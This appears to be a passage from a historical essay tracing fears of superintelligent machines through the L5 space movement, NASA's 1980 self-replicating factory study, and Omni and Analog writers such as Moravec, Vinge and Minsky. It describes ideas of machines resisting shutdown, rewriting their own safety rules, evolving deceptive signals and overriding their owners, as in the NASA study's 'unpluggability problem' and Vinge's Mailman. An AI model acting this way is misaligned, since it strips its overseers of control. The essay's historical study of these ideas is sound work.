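Timothy Leary, the former Harvard psychologist who had promoted LSD in the 1960s, came out of prison in the spring of 1976 and began promoting space migration. UC San Diego's *Timothy Leary will speak* (1977), a notice for one of his lectures, explains his slogan SMI²LE, which stood for space migration, intelligence increase and life extension. He brought some of the early members into L5. He also called O'Neill "the most important human being alive today", though O'Neill did not praise him in return.

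Leary's "intelligence increase" was about the human mind, though the phrase sounds like an interest in thinking machines. In *Space Migration*, the text of a talk, he promised an acceleration of intelligence inside "your own nervous system". This promise did not involve computers, so it doesn't count even as intelligence amplification. In the same passage he flatly predicted that more than half of his readers would live, work or vacation in orbit within a decade or two.

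Leary's main contribution was to promote the goals together, so that someone who came for the rockets also heard about life extension. Something like this happened to readers of the January 1977 newsletter, in which the longevity campaigner Saul Kent promised lifespans of at least 200 years. In *L5 News* (1977) that October, the activist Norie Huddle listed life extension, intelligence increase and the space program together as promising areas of research. She was an associate of Leary's, so her list shows that his combination of goals had spread, rather than that others had thought of it independently. There is also one direct account, from the reviewer in *Reason*, who recalled that Leary's books had introduced him to both L5 and life extension when he was young.

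### Who went on to nanotechnology, cryonics and AI

Drexler is the clearest case of someone who moved on from space colonies. As a student at MIT, he commented on a draft of O'Neill's article and helped plan the 1974 meeting. He then became O'Neill's first research assistant on colonies and one of L5's most active board members. By the late 1970s he was turning to machines the size of molecules. McCray attributes this shift to a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman and to advances in microelectronics and protein engineering. Distillations' *A Future without Limits* instead credits Drexler's work on solar sails, which use sunlight for propulsion and need extremely thin metal films. Both could be true, since working on such thin films would have given him good reason to think about how atoms are deposited.

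Drexler and Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to promote and prepare for nanotechnology, and they recruited first from the pro-space movement. James Bennett, a rocket entrepreneur who had been active in L5, helped them launch it. He told McCray that L5 had served as "a mine for lessons learned" and that the founders did not want another mass movement. The Foresight Institute wrote in 2002 that many people in its community had been active L5 members. Shared membership and participants' testimony both support this link, the strongest of the three.

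The link to cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, is weaker and came later, largely through Drexler. Californian cryonicists froze their first man in 1967, before O'Neill was well known, and for years they had no good explanation of how a frozen person would be revived. Drexler's proposed machines suggested a way, because they might repair tissue molecule by molecule, and he began speaking at cryonics conferences in the 1980s.

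Most of the people who linked AI to the space movement had worked in AI first. Minsky joined the Citizens Advisory Council on National Space Policy in 1981, long after he had made his name in AI. The preamble to the council's report is about national pride and military and economic advantage. The National Space Society's *NSS Pays Tribute to Late NSS Governor Dr. Marvin Minsky* reports that he also took part in the merger that created the society and supervised Drexler's thesis. Paul Werbos, whose 1974 doctoral thesis had described a way of training neural networks that later became standard, co-founded a space-colony group in Maryland in 1978 and wrote about Congress for L5 News. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, wrote for L5 News about skyhooks, long cables in orbit that could help to lift cargo. He returned to the subject in Moravec and Carley (1983), *The Rocket/Skyhook Combination*.

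Citizendium calls L5 a "Schelling point", a place where people converge without arranging it, for many who later became known in nanotechnology, cryonics, artificial intelligence and related fields. It names Drexler, Moravec and the physicist Robert Forward. The description is fair for nanotechnology but needs correcting for AI, because Minsky, Werbos and Moravec were all working on machine intelligence before they came to L5. Through L5 they met people from outside their own field.

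### Two accounts of the networks

Fred Turner, a historian of media at Stanford, explained in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) how Brand made himself useful to so many groups. He calls Brand's magazines and meetings "network forums", where people who would not otherwise have met wrote for the same pages or sat in the same room. They picked up one another's vocabulary and lent one another respectability, and Brand gained influence by connecting them. The space-colony debate fits this account well, since it connected a physicist with the counterculture and a large young readership. In May 1976, L5 News ran an item headed "Stewart Brand: Our Man in the Counter-Culture" (National Space Society, *L5 News 1976 Issues*).

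McCray emphasizes the engineers more than the broker. He calls people like O'Neill and Drexler "visioneers" because they imagined a changed society and also did detailed technical studies of how to build it. They mostly worked outside the usual research-grant system, with money from private foundations, entrepreneurs and interested citizens. This gave them freedom, but it also meant that their work avoided peer review. Their followers formed what he calls "textual communities", groups that gather around shared writings. A newsletter reader who knew *The High Frontier*, O'Neill's 1977 book, could follow an argument about nanotechnology ten years later because it had the same structure and often the same author.

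McCray's evidence for a special Californian culture is less convincing. By his own count, only about a third of the pro-space groups were in California. L5 had its headquarters in Arizona. Drexler did his early work in Massachusetts and moved to Silicon Valley only in 1985.

Both accounts explain how people could take up a new subject while keeping the same friends, but neither shows that they brought any particular idea with them. For the worry about superintelligent machines, the obvious place to look for evidence is the newsletter.

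### What *L5 News* printed about thinking machines

*L5 News* printed very little about intelligent machines. The National Space Society's lists of contents, *L5 News 1975 Issues* and its counterparts for 1976 through 1979, cover all fifty-two issues from September 1975 to December 1979. The articles listed cover subjects such as solar power, asteroid mining, space farming, Soviet space stations and whether bees could navigate in a colony. No title mentions artificial intelligence or the ultraintelligent machine. The lists give only the main articles, so a remark about robots inside a piece on factories would not show up. For the 1980s the society reproduces only a selection, so the absence of a topic there is much weaker evidence.

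The selection does include one substantial article, Drexler (1984), *Space and Advanced Technology*. He reported that space advocates "have commonly seen AI systems and robots as threats", so members evidently discussed the subject. But they were worried about jobs. If robots could do the work in orbit, there would be no reason to pay to send people, and the case for colonies would collapse. Drexler replied that automation would make spacecraft cheap well before it made workers unnecessary. After that, he wrote, it would no longer matter whether space needed people, because "it will suffice that some want to go." This is a good answer about jobs, provided people still own the machines and decide what they build.

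Drexler then described something close to Good's intelligence explosion. He discussed EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that invented rules of thumb, evaluated how well they worked and revised them. With help from its users, it had designed the winning fleet in two national war-game tournaments. Drexler used the name "technical AI" for systems that do engineering without imitating people. He expected technical AI to reach a turning point and then speed up engineering many times over, probably within the five to ten years it took to develop one generation of space hardware. He did not cite Good or ask whether such systems might pursue aims of their own. His explicit warning was about molecular machines: "without great care we may not survive the arrival of assembler technology".

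He also told readers that they could not opt out of these technologies. He wrote that military and economic competition would "virtually guarantee" their arrival, and that only "global disaster or global dictatorship" could stop the race. This is close to the rivalry argument of 1966, though there is no evidence that he took it from there. L5's own history should have made him more careful. Five years earlier he had lobbied against the Moon Treaty because he thought a few clauses could hold back a whole industry, and in 1980 he had watched a subcommittee stop work on solar power satellites over $5.5 million. These cases were smaller than a worldwide race, but they show that a technology with enthusiastic backers can stall for ordinary reasons.

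On this evidence, L5 brought people together and spread a way of arguing, but it did not spread the worry about superintelligent machines, at least in the 1970s. Several people who later wrote about such machines belonged to L5 or published in its newsletter, but no document shows that any of them came across the idea there. They could have discussed it at conferences or over the telephone, which is how L5 did most of its business, without leaving a record. They certainly shared practice in reasoning from physical law to far-off technologies, and in ignoring ridicule.

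Others in the movement saw intelligent machines mostly as equipment. A workshop of O'Neill's Space Studies Institute judged that pushing AI as far as complete machine autonomy would be "uneconomical and unnecessary", according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that copy themselves. People on Earth could control many of the jobs by radio, and the only person who couldn't be replaced in space was the repairman. As late as 1988, Toth-Fejel's *Machine Intelligence in Space*, a paper for a space development conference in Denver, introduced intelligent machines as the best tools for settling space.

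*Space Solar Power Review* (1981) reported on a paper by Robert Freitas, who wrote *Xenology*, about a lunar factory that would grow from a 100-ton "seed". Robots would do the mining, processing and assembly, at first with help from human technicians. In the discussion of the paper, a Professor Arnold asked what the simplest robot was that could build a machine more complex than itself. He was asking about the threshold that von Neumann had described in 1949.

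## What did NASA's 1980 study of self-replicating factories say about losing control of machines?

The lunar factory that Freitas described in 1981 came out of a summer study NASA sponsored in 1980. Most of the study's report is about engineering, but one chapter has about seven pages on whether people could keep control of intelligent machines that build copies of themselves. The worry about superintelligent machines had therefore reached an official government publication.

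### How NASA came to consider machines that copy themselves

NASA's first concern was cost. In 1977 it set up a Study Group on Machine Intelligence and Robotics under the astronomer Carl Sagan. Its members included Minsky, Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, and Peter Hart, who ran the AI center at the institute that had built Shakey. The group finished in December 1978, after about 2,500 hours of work, and judged NASA to be 5 to 15 years behind the leading edge of computer science.

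*Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1979), the executive summary of a NASA study group's findings, argues for more autonomous machines mainly on grounds of efficiency. A spacecraft in the outer solar system may wait hours for instructions from Earth, so it has to handle emergencies itself. Machines would take over more and more routine decisions, "leaving high-level decisions to human beings." One danger the group did discuss was to workers. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operating company offered high wages to short people who would enter highly radioactive areas, and the group suggested keeping robots at nuclear plants to do this work instead.

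In June 1979 the NASA Advisory Council, a panel of senior scientists, engineers and authors, held a workshop at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, because it feared that the space program had lost its vision of the future. Robert Frosch, who ran NASA, later called the workshop "something of a 'put up job'" that he and the council's chairman had arranged to encourage wilder thinking. He recalled in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that he spent most of the workshop with a group on remote-controlled and automatic machines that included the novelist James Michener.

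According to NASA's history of these meetings, the group estimated that 100 tons of ordinary machinery would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, while machinery that could also copy itself would need less than 20. The arithmetic works if the machinery doubles every year. The first 100 tons would make about 167 tons of cells a year. After thirteen years there would be 8,192 times as much machinery, enough to make almost 1.4 million tons of cells in the next year.

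Frosch presented the idea to the Commonwealth Club of San Francisco that September. He credited it to the physicist Freeman Dyson and said that engineers could develop such a machine in "a decade or so". Some NASA officials were embarrassed and privately told the magazine *Omni* that the agency had no detailed plan for self-replicating robots.

The last meeting before the summer study took place in June 1980 at Pajaro Dunes, on the California coast, where 23 scientists, NASA staff and science fiction writers, including the novelist Jerry Pournelle, spent a week thinking up missions. The self-replicating lunar factory caused the most excitement. The group also imagined a "Hive" of intelligent mining machines in the asteroid belt, which would start copying itself in 2040, taking five years to make each copy, and lead to 1,000 Hives by 2080. *Applications*, the part of the final report that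 describes the Hive, repeats these figures uncorrected. Forty years allow only eight doublings, which gives 256 Hives.

### The ten weeks at Santa Clara

The summer study ran from June 23 to August 29, 1980, at the University of Santa Clara. Eighteen university teachers worked with fifteen NASA engineers. For the first two weeks, researchers from SRI International (formerly the Stanford Research Institute) lectured them on artificial intelligence. The participants then worked out four missions: a satellite system that interprets its own pictures of the Earth, a robot explorer for Saturn's moon Titan, a factory in Earth orbit, and the self-replicating factory on the Moon.

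The study almost dropped the lunar factory. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which Freitas wrote with the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, reports that the study's leaders had quietly decided to avoid full self-replication as too controversial. Frosch came to Santa Clara in the third week and insisted that somebody work on it. Four members of the orbital-factory team then broke away to do so: Freitas, Rodger Cliff of NASA, the University of Michigan computer scientist Richard Laing, and Georg von Tiesenhausen, a NASA engineer who had worked on the German V-2 rocket. In the official history, all four teams were in place from the start. Freitas was one of the four who broke away and had an interest in telling a good story, but he was there, and his version explains why the subject that NASA's administrator cared about most ended up with only four people.

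Long and Healy, the study's co-directors, issued a technical summary, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1980), about two weeks after the study ended. NASA published the full report, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, under the same title in 1982 as Conference Publication 2255.

### Why a factory on the Moon raised the question of control

The breakaway team's 100-ton seed would have three sections. One would extract chemical elements from lunar soil, another would turn them into components, and a third would assemble the components into machines. Paving robots would prepare the ground, and a canopy of solar cells would supply power. The team assumed that the seed could make its own weight in new machinery in a year.

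If it doubles every year, 100 tons of machinery becomes 3,200 tons after five years and 102,400 after ten. Long and Healy put the power supply after ten years at 2 gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. Another ten years would bring the total to roughly 105 million tons. Half of the machinery is always less than a year old. If each new machine has the same faults as the machine that built it, a fault that takes engineers a year to diagnose will be in twice as many machines by the time they finish.

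*Applications* instead gives the number of units as e<sup>T/t</sup>, where T is the time since the start and t is the time one unit takes to copy itself. With a one-year copying time, this gives about 22,000 units after ten years, compared with 1,024 from doubling. The formula treats growth as continuous, as if a half-built factory were already building others, so doubling is the better model for machines that must be complete before they can start work. Under either model, travel would not slow the growth much, because even a population covering most of a planet's surface would have to spread by no more than a few meters an hour.

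The factory would have no people on site because human labor in space was so expensive. NASA estimated that keeping one person in orbit cost about $2 million a year, and an astronaut could work outside for only an hour or two a day. Each hour of labor therefore cost around $10,000, against $10 to $100 on the ground. Without people there, the machines would have to find their own materials, decide when to build copies of themselves, repair one another, scrap worn-out parts and resist false commands. Because the team could not foresee everything that might go wrong at the factory, they wrote that "we shall have to supply it with goals".

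Long and Healy were more reassuring. They expected people to keep deciding what kinds of factory to build, how many, when and where, and to send those decisions by remote command. According to a note on the report's cover painting, human beings are in the center because the participants believed humans would "continue to have a controlling role". Radio signals reach the Moon in little over a second, so remote control was reasonable for large decisions. But deciding how many factories to have is a much smaller job than supervising a thousand of them, and the main purpose of the design was to remove the need for supervisors.

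### The bulldozer driver and Asimov's laws

The team had little time to consider the implications of its factory and described that part of its work as a blueprint for further study. It began its discussion of control by advising anyone who creates large, poorly understood systems to look for "unforeseen dangers to our continued existence." The team distinguished two dangers. Artificial intelligences "could conceivably become adversaries, whether they reproduce or not," and self-replicating machines could be a threat however stupid they were. On Earth, such machines might take land and energy from people or smother them in waste. The team expected advanced forms of both technologies within several decades, so it thought the question had become practical.

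The study illustrated the problem of giving orders with a strong, literal-minded idiot at the controls of a bulldozer. Told to drive into the parking lot, he does so whether or not it is full of cars. The team's examples of such literal-mindedness were Private Zero, a character in the comic strip *Beetle Bailey*, and "present-day computers". The team wanted machines that would do what is good for people even when people had forgotten to specify it or did not know how. The problem closely resembles Wiener's monkey's paw, but the chapter's reference list does not include Wiener, so the resemblance alone does not show that the team drew on him. Wiener had also placed the responsibility on the designers, while the team hoped that a sufficiently sensible machine would fill in what designers left out.

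The obvious candidate for a rule was the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey orders that don't conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. The team called the laws an excellent prescription "of what is required but not of how to accomplish it." Typing the First Law into a computer neither defines harm for the machine nor makes it follow the law.

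The team then proposed its own conditions: the robot must not injure people, and must have common sense, intelligence and consciousness. The team thought such a robot would protect people as well as it could and would never make the same kind of mistake twice. But the ban on injury restates Asimov's law. The other conditions might help a robot recognize harm, but they don't explain why it would avoid causing any, so the team repeated the mistake it had just pointed out in Asimov.

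The study's advice about timing was more original. It warned that consciousness might arise by itself as computers grew more complex, and that if this happened before the other qualities developed, the result "could be catastrophic for mankind." Researchers should therefore make sure of those qualities first. Developing safeguards before the hazard is sensible, but two of the supposed safeguards, common sense and intelligence, would also make a hostile machine hard to stop.

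### Why fixed goals might not stay fixed

The team argued that even if designers found the right rules and built them in, the rules might not last. A machine that has to survive and copy itself in an unpredictable place needs to be able to rewrite some of its own programs, so it might also rewrite the ones that restrain it. Wiring the rules permanently into the hardware would not make them fully secure, because a machine that can repair itself can also alter itself. The team considered other safeguards but did not completely trust any of them. Laing, a team member, had already shown in theory that a machine could reproduce by inspecting its own structure, without starting from a description of it.

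This shows that a machine could change its rules, but not why it would want to. The team wrote of machines "desirous of doing so" but did not say where the desire would come from. A machine that really aimed to protect people would have good reason to keep that aim, because it would protect them less well without it. The argument is stronger for accidents, because a machine that keeps revising its programs to mine more efficiently could easily damage a safety rule without wanting to.

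The team concluded that it was "nearly impossible, as with people, to absolutely guarantee" good behavior. It added that people could teach machines right and wrong, and that machines would probably be more faithful to a moral standard than people are. It gave no reason for this claim, which is surprising right after an explanation of how machines might escape their rules.

### Keeping the numbers down

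The team thought large factories would be fairly easy to control. Engineers could build in a limit on the number of generations, or send a signal from Earth to cut the power. Cutting the power would work because a factory gets its energy from a central plant, unlike an animal, which makes energy in every cell. The team also expected engineers to have trouble just keeping the machines running, and doubted that the machines would "soon be able to do much more than we expect."

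The team was less confident about controlling machines weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tons. Once there were enough of them, people might find control "almost physically impossible." One proposed remedy was to build predators that would hunt the machines and take them apart. The team noted that even a steady supply of predators could hold down an exponentially growing population, as long as they destroyed machines much faster than the machines copied themselves. But this works only if the predators come early. If each predator could dismantle 100 machines a year and a workshop released 100 predators at the start of each year, they would finish off 1,000 machines within weeks. Against a million machines that doubled every year, they would dismantle about 10,000 in the first year while the others added nearly a million. The team preferred to build a population limit into the machines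 from the start, for example by making them infertile when they became too crowded.

None of these limits would stop people who wanted more machines, even if the machines themselves were perfectly obedient. The team suggested that a company might sell only a "mule", a factory with its ability to copy itself removed. But it expected a black market in kits to restore that ability, and did not see how any government or company could hold back the spread of the technology for long.

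### The unpluggability problem

The team observed that many people take comfort in the thought that they can always pull the plug. It called the difficulty with this the "unpluggability problem", though its discussion describes two difficulties.

One difficulty comes from dependence. The team asked whether Americans could switch off all their computers, or "unplug" the Social Security Administration, which pays the country's pensions. People can't unplug the agency because millions of them need its checks, not because a clever machine prevents it. The team also pointed out that undoing the industrial revolution would now kill hundreds of millions of people, though many people say they would like to undo it. Minsky had made a similar point in *Life* ten years earlier. I find this half of the problem more convincing because it requires no assumptions about future machines and has already happened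 with much simpler technology.

The other difficulty is that the machine might resist. An artificial system could learn to avoid being switched off, much as people learn to defend themselves. The team cited *Machine Takeover*, a 1977 book by Frank George, on this point. The team asked whether designers could always guarantee that someone outside the machine could shut it down, and what sort of machine would be the first to escape. It reached no firm conclusion and called for urgent research before such machines came into wide use. It added in parentheses that keeping ultimate control was "by no means a foregone conclusion", since people might not want to.

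Part of the team's thinking on this question came from Jerry Gravander, a member of the Titan team who taught in the humanities department at Clarkson College in New York. He was one of the few participants in the study who were not engineers or scientists.

### How machines might come to deceive one another

Good and Wiener had written about the behavior of a single machine. The team also considered a population of machines, in which selection could favor behavior that nobody had designed. A factory's program works like its genes. If a change in the program makes a factory produce more copies of itself, and the copies inherit the change, factories with the change become more common.

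In the team's simplest case, a machine reproduces at the expense of its other work. Suppose there are eight factories after three years, and one starts copying itself every six months while the others still take a year. By the tenth year, the seven sound factories have become 896, while the faulty one has become 16,384 that make nothing useful.

Deception would take a few more steps to evolve. The biologist William Hamilton had shown in 1964 why natural selection can favor animals that help their relatives. By the same reasoning, factories that repair and supply their own kind, and dismantle strangers, would leave more copies than factories that help everyone. They would need to tell relatives from strangers, and because inspecting a possible enemy up close is dangerous, they would come to rely on an outward signal. A stranger that happened to give the right signal would receive repairs and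 materials, and could use the resources it saved to make more copies that gave the same false signal. Machines able to detect the fraud would then do better than those it fooled. No one programs the machines to deceive at any stage, and the machines don't have to intend it.

The team then discussed cooperation between strangers, using an argument that the biologist Robert Trivers had published in 1971. Long-lived machines that meet repeatedly can gain by trading favors, and also by accepting favors without returning them. The team reported that some biologists thought such calculations had driven the growth of the human brain. It suggested that if machines ever became that sophisticated, people might have no further right to command them and should "quietly emancipate them."

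This argument depends on copies that differ from their parents. Engineers can check a digital program against the original and reject any copy with a single wrong character, which no animal can do with its genes. Ten yearly doublings also produce only ten generations, and evolution usually needs many more. The team partly answered these objections, since it expected factories to adapt their offspring to new surroundings and their programs to grow longer each generation. Designers could forbid such changes, but the factory would then cope badly with places nobody has visited. The argument is more serious for machines sent to the asteroids for centuries than for a lunar plant that engineers on Earth can inspect.

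### What the team had read

The chapter's citations show that its writers knew of several earlier statements of the worry. They cited Good's 1965 paper when admitting that nobody knew how to give a robot common sense, intelligence or consciousness, but did not mention his intelligence explosion there. Elsewhere the chapter says that some have called the self-replicating factory "the last machine we need ever build". This sounds like Good's line about the last invention, applied to a factory instead of a mind and again without his condition that the machine be docile. The phrase has no citation, so the borrowing is likely but unproven.

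The study cited James Hogan's 1979 science fiction novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* for the idea that consciousness might appear in a "totally uncontrolled experiment". It also quoted a prediction of extinction from James Wesley's 1974 book *Ecophysics*. Freitas had already used that prediction in *Xenology*, so he probably brought it to the study. The study supported the prediction by comparing processing speeds per kilogram, which were at least a million times higher for silicon chips than for the human brain. It called this a disparity "in potential intelligence", though a fast chip has no intelligence without a useful program.

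The NASA study also quoted Ralph Wendell Burhoe, who had asked in the journal *Zygon* in 1971 whether people would become the "household pets" of a computer kingdom. *Life* had printed Minsky's line about pets a year earlier, but there is no evidence that Burhoe had seen it.

After these warnings, the study becomes more optimistic. "Not everyone is so unduly pessimistic," it says, and it describes a partnership of humans and machines as the most exciting of the possible futures it names. People might live inside huge habitats that copied themselves and spread to other stars, which would protect the species from any disaster on one planet. The study does not discuss what would happen if the habitats' machines went wrong in the ways it described a few pages earlier.

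The summer study and the space-colony movement shared people and sources. The reference list also includes O'Neill's article and book on space colonies, and a 1977 paper on lunar resources that Drexler wrote with three others. One co-author, David Criswell, led the orbital-factory team that Freitas and his colleagues had left.

### What NASA did next

The team asked NASA for a demonstration that it expected to take about five years and cost between $5 million and $50 million. One robot would assemble a second from ready-made parts, copy its own software onto a disk, put the disk into the new robot and press the start button. The second robot would then build a third. The team also recommended studying the consequences, which Long and Healy had listed as social, political and economic. By 1982 Freitas and Gilbreath had added "military" to the list.

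The report also includes a draft invitation for research proposals on 24 topics. Most are about mining and robotics, but one is "Consciousness, goal-directed behavior, and free will in large-scale systems", and the team wanted NASA to send the invitation to departments of philosophy and law as well as engineering. Ten years after Good called for an association, this was a practical way to pay university researchers to start working on the problem.

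The plan had depended heavily on Frosch, the NASA administrator, who had pushed it on a reluctant study group. He left when the presidency changed hands in 1981, and the new leadership declined to fund the plan. Von Tiesenhausen formally proposed a further study, but nothing seems to have come of it. Charles Rosen, who had founded the robotics group at the Stanford Research Institute, tried to interest the National Science Foundation and failed. In June 1983 Frosch wrote to Freitas that he knew of "no one now working seriously on it".

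The factory design did find readers. Freitas (1981) presented it to engineers as a problem of growth and materials, and some of them have since worked on whether a factory can make all its own parts. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a much later engineering paper, calls the NASA work a "landmark" study and takes up the same question. Freitas and Merkle list other descendants of the study, among them a master's thesis, a Japanese plan for a lunar base built by robots, several online fan clubs and another novel by Hogan, who had earlier supplied an idea to the NASA report.

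There is much less evidence that anyone used the pages on control. Freitas and Merkle's own account of the study describes the factory, the funding and the quarrel over the fourth team, but leaves out the bulldozer driver, the deceptive signals and the off switch. The report certainly spread the idea of self-replicating factories, but no citation or testimony yet shows that it spread the worry about losing control of them to people who later acted on it.

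## How did science magazines bring superhuman machines to a mass readership?

While NASA's team was designing its lunar factory, people could already read about machines that would outthink them in magazines that sold for a couple of dollars. *Omni*, a glossy monthly, had taken an interest in the head of NASA before the summer study met. Emory University's listing of the February 1980 issue includes "Frosch Drops a Bomb" alongside pieces on UFOs and atom smashers and the first part of a story titled "Why Dolphins Don't Bite."

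### *Omni* and *Analog*

Kathy Keeton, who ran *Penthouse* with Bob Guccione, started *Omni* in 1978. She wanted it to cover both science and science fiction, according to *The Future According To 1981*, The Awl's appreciation of a single issue. Guccione directed the design, so it looked like *Penthouse* without the nudes. *Premature Prophets*, Reason's review of McCray's book on O'Neill and Drexler, puts *Omni*'s circulation in the early 1980s at more than 1 million copies a month. By comparison, the L5 Society had about 4,000 members in 1981. *Omni*'s print edition lasted until 1995 and a website until 1998.

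*Analog* was older and aimed at science fiction fans, but it also ran factual articles, and by the 1980s its full title was *Analog Science Fiction/Science Fact*. Ben Bova edited it for seven years, then moved to *Omni*, where he became fiction editor and later executive editor. In *Omni*'s May 1981 issue, he argued that science fiction let the magazine show "dimensions of the future that cannot be seen in any other way." The same issue included an essay by O'Neill about life in 2081, stories by Ray Bradbury and William Gibson, a report on UFOs in China, and mock awards for gullibility from the professional debunker James Randi.

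*Omni* sometimes ran fact and fiction together. In July 1982 it printed Gibson's "Burning Chrome", the story that introduced the word "cyberspace", and followed its first part with an article on the film *Tron*. Xirdalium's *omni collection online* points out that the computer-generated stills from the film look like illustrations for the story. This did Gibson no harm, but it was riskier for a scientist making a serious forecast, because readers had few ways to tell how much of it he would defend to his colleagues.

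### Moravec's arithmetic

Moravec came to the subject of superhuman machines through his work at Stanford, where he was trying to make a robot vehicle steer around obstacles with a television camera. His program took several minutes to process each picture. He concluded that AI was struggling mainly because its computers were far too weak. He thought researchers had stopped saying so partly because the admission might make the field look impractical and cost it funding. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) tried to work out how much more computing power AI needed. He revised the essay in 1978, and *Analog* printed it in 1979.

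He started with vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, and the eye handles about ten images a second. He assumed that the visual cortex applies about a thousand simple operations to each image, which makes 10,000 operations a second, each on a picture of a million points. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was at least 1.6 million times too slow.

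Moravec made a second estimate from the number of neurons. If a person has 40 billion neurons, and each can switch on or off a thousand times a second, together they can process 40 trillion bits a second. He put the PDP-10 computer at 8.5 million bits a second. He called the ratio "about a million", though it is nearer 5 million. The two estimates support each other less than he suggested, because the first covers only vision and the second covers the entire nervous system.

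Moravec next asked when anyone could afford such a machine. The price of an electronic switch had been falling tenfold every five years. He expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five, as manufacturers put cheap processors into cars and washing machines, and then tenfold in the five after that. At that pace, a thousandfold fall would take ten years instead of fifteen. A million dollars bought about a thousand small computers in 1978. He expected the same sum to buy the equivalent of a million by 1988, which he thought enough to match a human being.

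Moravec's assumption about software was bolder. He compared AI with flight, where inventors had struggled for years with engines too weak to lift them, although with enough power even "a shingle will fly." He was right that faster machines would let researchers test more ideas, and AI later came to depend on enormous amounts of computing. But a fast computer still needs a program, and he expected the right programs within ten years mainly because big computers are a great help to programmers.

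In the last part of the article, Moravec predicted that machines as clever as people would be cheaper to make and maintain, and that people could put them to work as engineers on their own hardware and software. Each generation would be smarter than the last. "Regardless of how benevolent these machines are made, homo sapiens will simply be outclassed," he wrote. This is very close to Good's intelligence explosion, but the article's references don't include Good, and Moravec could have reached the idea through his own work. His conclusion is also harsher than Good's, because people lose their position through economic competition even if every machine stays docile.

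He applied the argument to O'Neill's colonies, which he expected people to build. Robots would not need air, gravity or decoration, so a society of machines could turn lunar material into factories and double in size much faster than a human settlement could. In mixed communities, the people would become "a parasitic drag", and the communities with the fewest people would grow fastest. Drexler tried to calm this fear in *L5 News* five years later, without saying whose arguments he had in mind.

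Moravec thought the outcome "may not be as bad as it sounds". He argued that a virus, an asteroid or an invasion would sooner or later wipe out a species that had held back its own progress, and that the machines would preserve human culture and could even recreate living people. But a plan that guards against human extinction by replacing human beings needs a good reason to expect the machines to bring them back, and he suggested only that doing so might someday be appropriate. Earlier in the same article, he proposed a computer of a million processors that reserved a special class of messages, which ordinary programs could not send, for stopping a process that had got out of control. He did not ask whether anything similar would work on a machine cleverer than its operators.

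Moravec offered people who did not want to be outclassed a way to join the machines. A surgeon, probably a robot, would copy a clump of about 100 neurons into a computer program while the patient was awake. The patient would press a button to switch between the real clump and the simulated one, and if there was no difference, the surgeon would remove the original and go on to the next. At the end, the patient's mind would run on a computer, at perhaps a thousand times its old speed.

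The more technical version of the essay was still a memo that readers had to request from Moravec. *Analog* published the argument, while he might have waited a long time for a journal to accept it, especially the last part.

### The Mailman and Minsky's three risks

Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, was writing a novella on similar themes at about the same time. In *True Risks?*, the historian Janet Abbate traces the novella to a real conversation. Vinge and a stranger were logged into the same computer under false names, each trying to find out who the other was. Vinge eventually excused himself by saying that he was really a program and would give himself away if he kept talking.

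Vinge (1981), in *True Names*, turned this joke into a plot. Hackers who meet in a shared imaginary world find that someone called the Mailman is secretly taking over the government's computers. For thirty years the government has let programs allocate resources, suggest laws and plan military strategy. Investigators notice the tampering only because a few departments of the Federal Screw Standards Commission still keep paper records. About 30 percent of the programs they can check have been altered. The Mailman never converses in real time and can take a day or two to reply.

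He turns out to be a security program. A team at the National Security Agency designed it to run inside large systems and grow in power whatever its operators did. The project's managers cancelled it, but somebody left a copy of the program running. It needs hours of computing for a few seconds of self-awareness, which explains the slow replies. One of the hackers, an old woman called Erythrina, says afterward that he was only doing what he was designed to do, which was to protect the system from everyone, "even its owners."

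This is a better story about control than most from the 1960s, because the harm follows from an instruction that must have looked sensible to the people who wrote it. The ending is less reassuring than it sounds. Erythrina adapts the Mailman's program to hold her own mind, and the hero, who could still stop her, decides to trust her. He reflects that every race reaches a point where its future depends on "the goodwill of one or two persons". He has known her for years, but mostly through a false identity, and he cannot check what she will be like once she is far more powerful.

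Minsky liked the novella enough to give a speech about it at a science fiction awards banquet, and the publisher then asked him for an afterword. Abbate dates this to 1983, but the edition came out in November 1984. A draft of the afterword, called Minsky's "Society of Mind" version, is dated October 1, 1984.

Minsky predicted that people would stop writing programs line by line. They would describe what they wanted, and "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. He saw three risks in this:

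- People deceive themselves about what they want. They imagine a self with clear wishes that are merely hard to put into words, and Minsky thought no such self existed.
- The more freedom a servant has in choosing how to carry out a wish, the more ways it has to misread it. Minsky's examples included "The Monkey's Paw", the story Wiener had used in 1960.
- People will be tempted to build programs that pursue goals and also make themselves more powerful. It would then take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for the machines to put their own goals first.

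The first risk goes further than Wiener's warning, which assumed that people have a purpose they really want. If Minsky was right, a machine could understand its owner perfectly and still have no definite purpose to carry out. Minsky supported the third and gravest risk only with fiction. He cited *Colossus*, Clarke's computer HAL, the Mailman, and Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which robots protect people from themselves. These examples show how a machine might come to put its own goals first, but they aren't evidence that a slight accident would be enough to cause this.

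A co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory had now described the danger in print under his own name, so no journalist could have misquoted him. He did not propose a remedy. In the next paragraph he moved on to whether Erythrina's copy would really be Erythrina, and he spent most of the afterword on his theory of how the human mind works. Other AI researchers were also unlikely to look for a warning in a science fiction paperback.

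### Vinge's column of January 1983

*Omni* opened each issue with a guest column or editorial called "First Word". In January 1983, Vinge wrote a "First Word" of about 900 words introducing the singularity, the idea he is now best known for. "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," he wrote, and history would then reach "a kind of singularity", a change as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the passage in its entry for *Singularity*.

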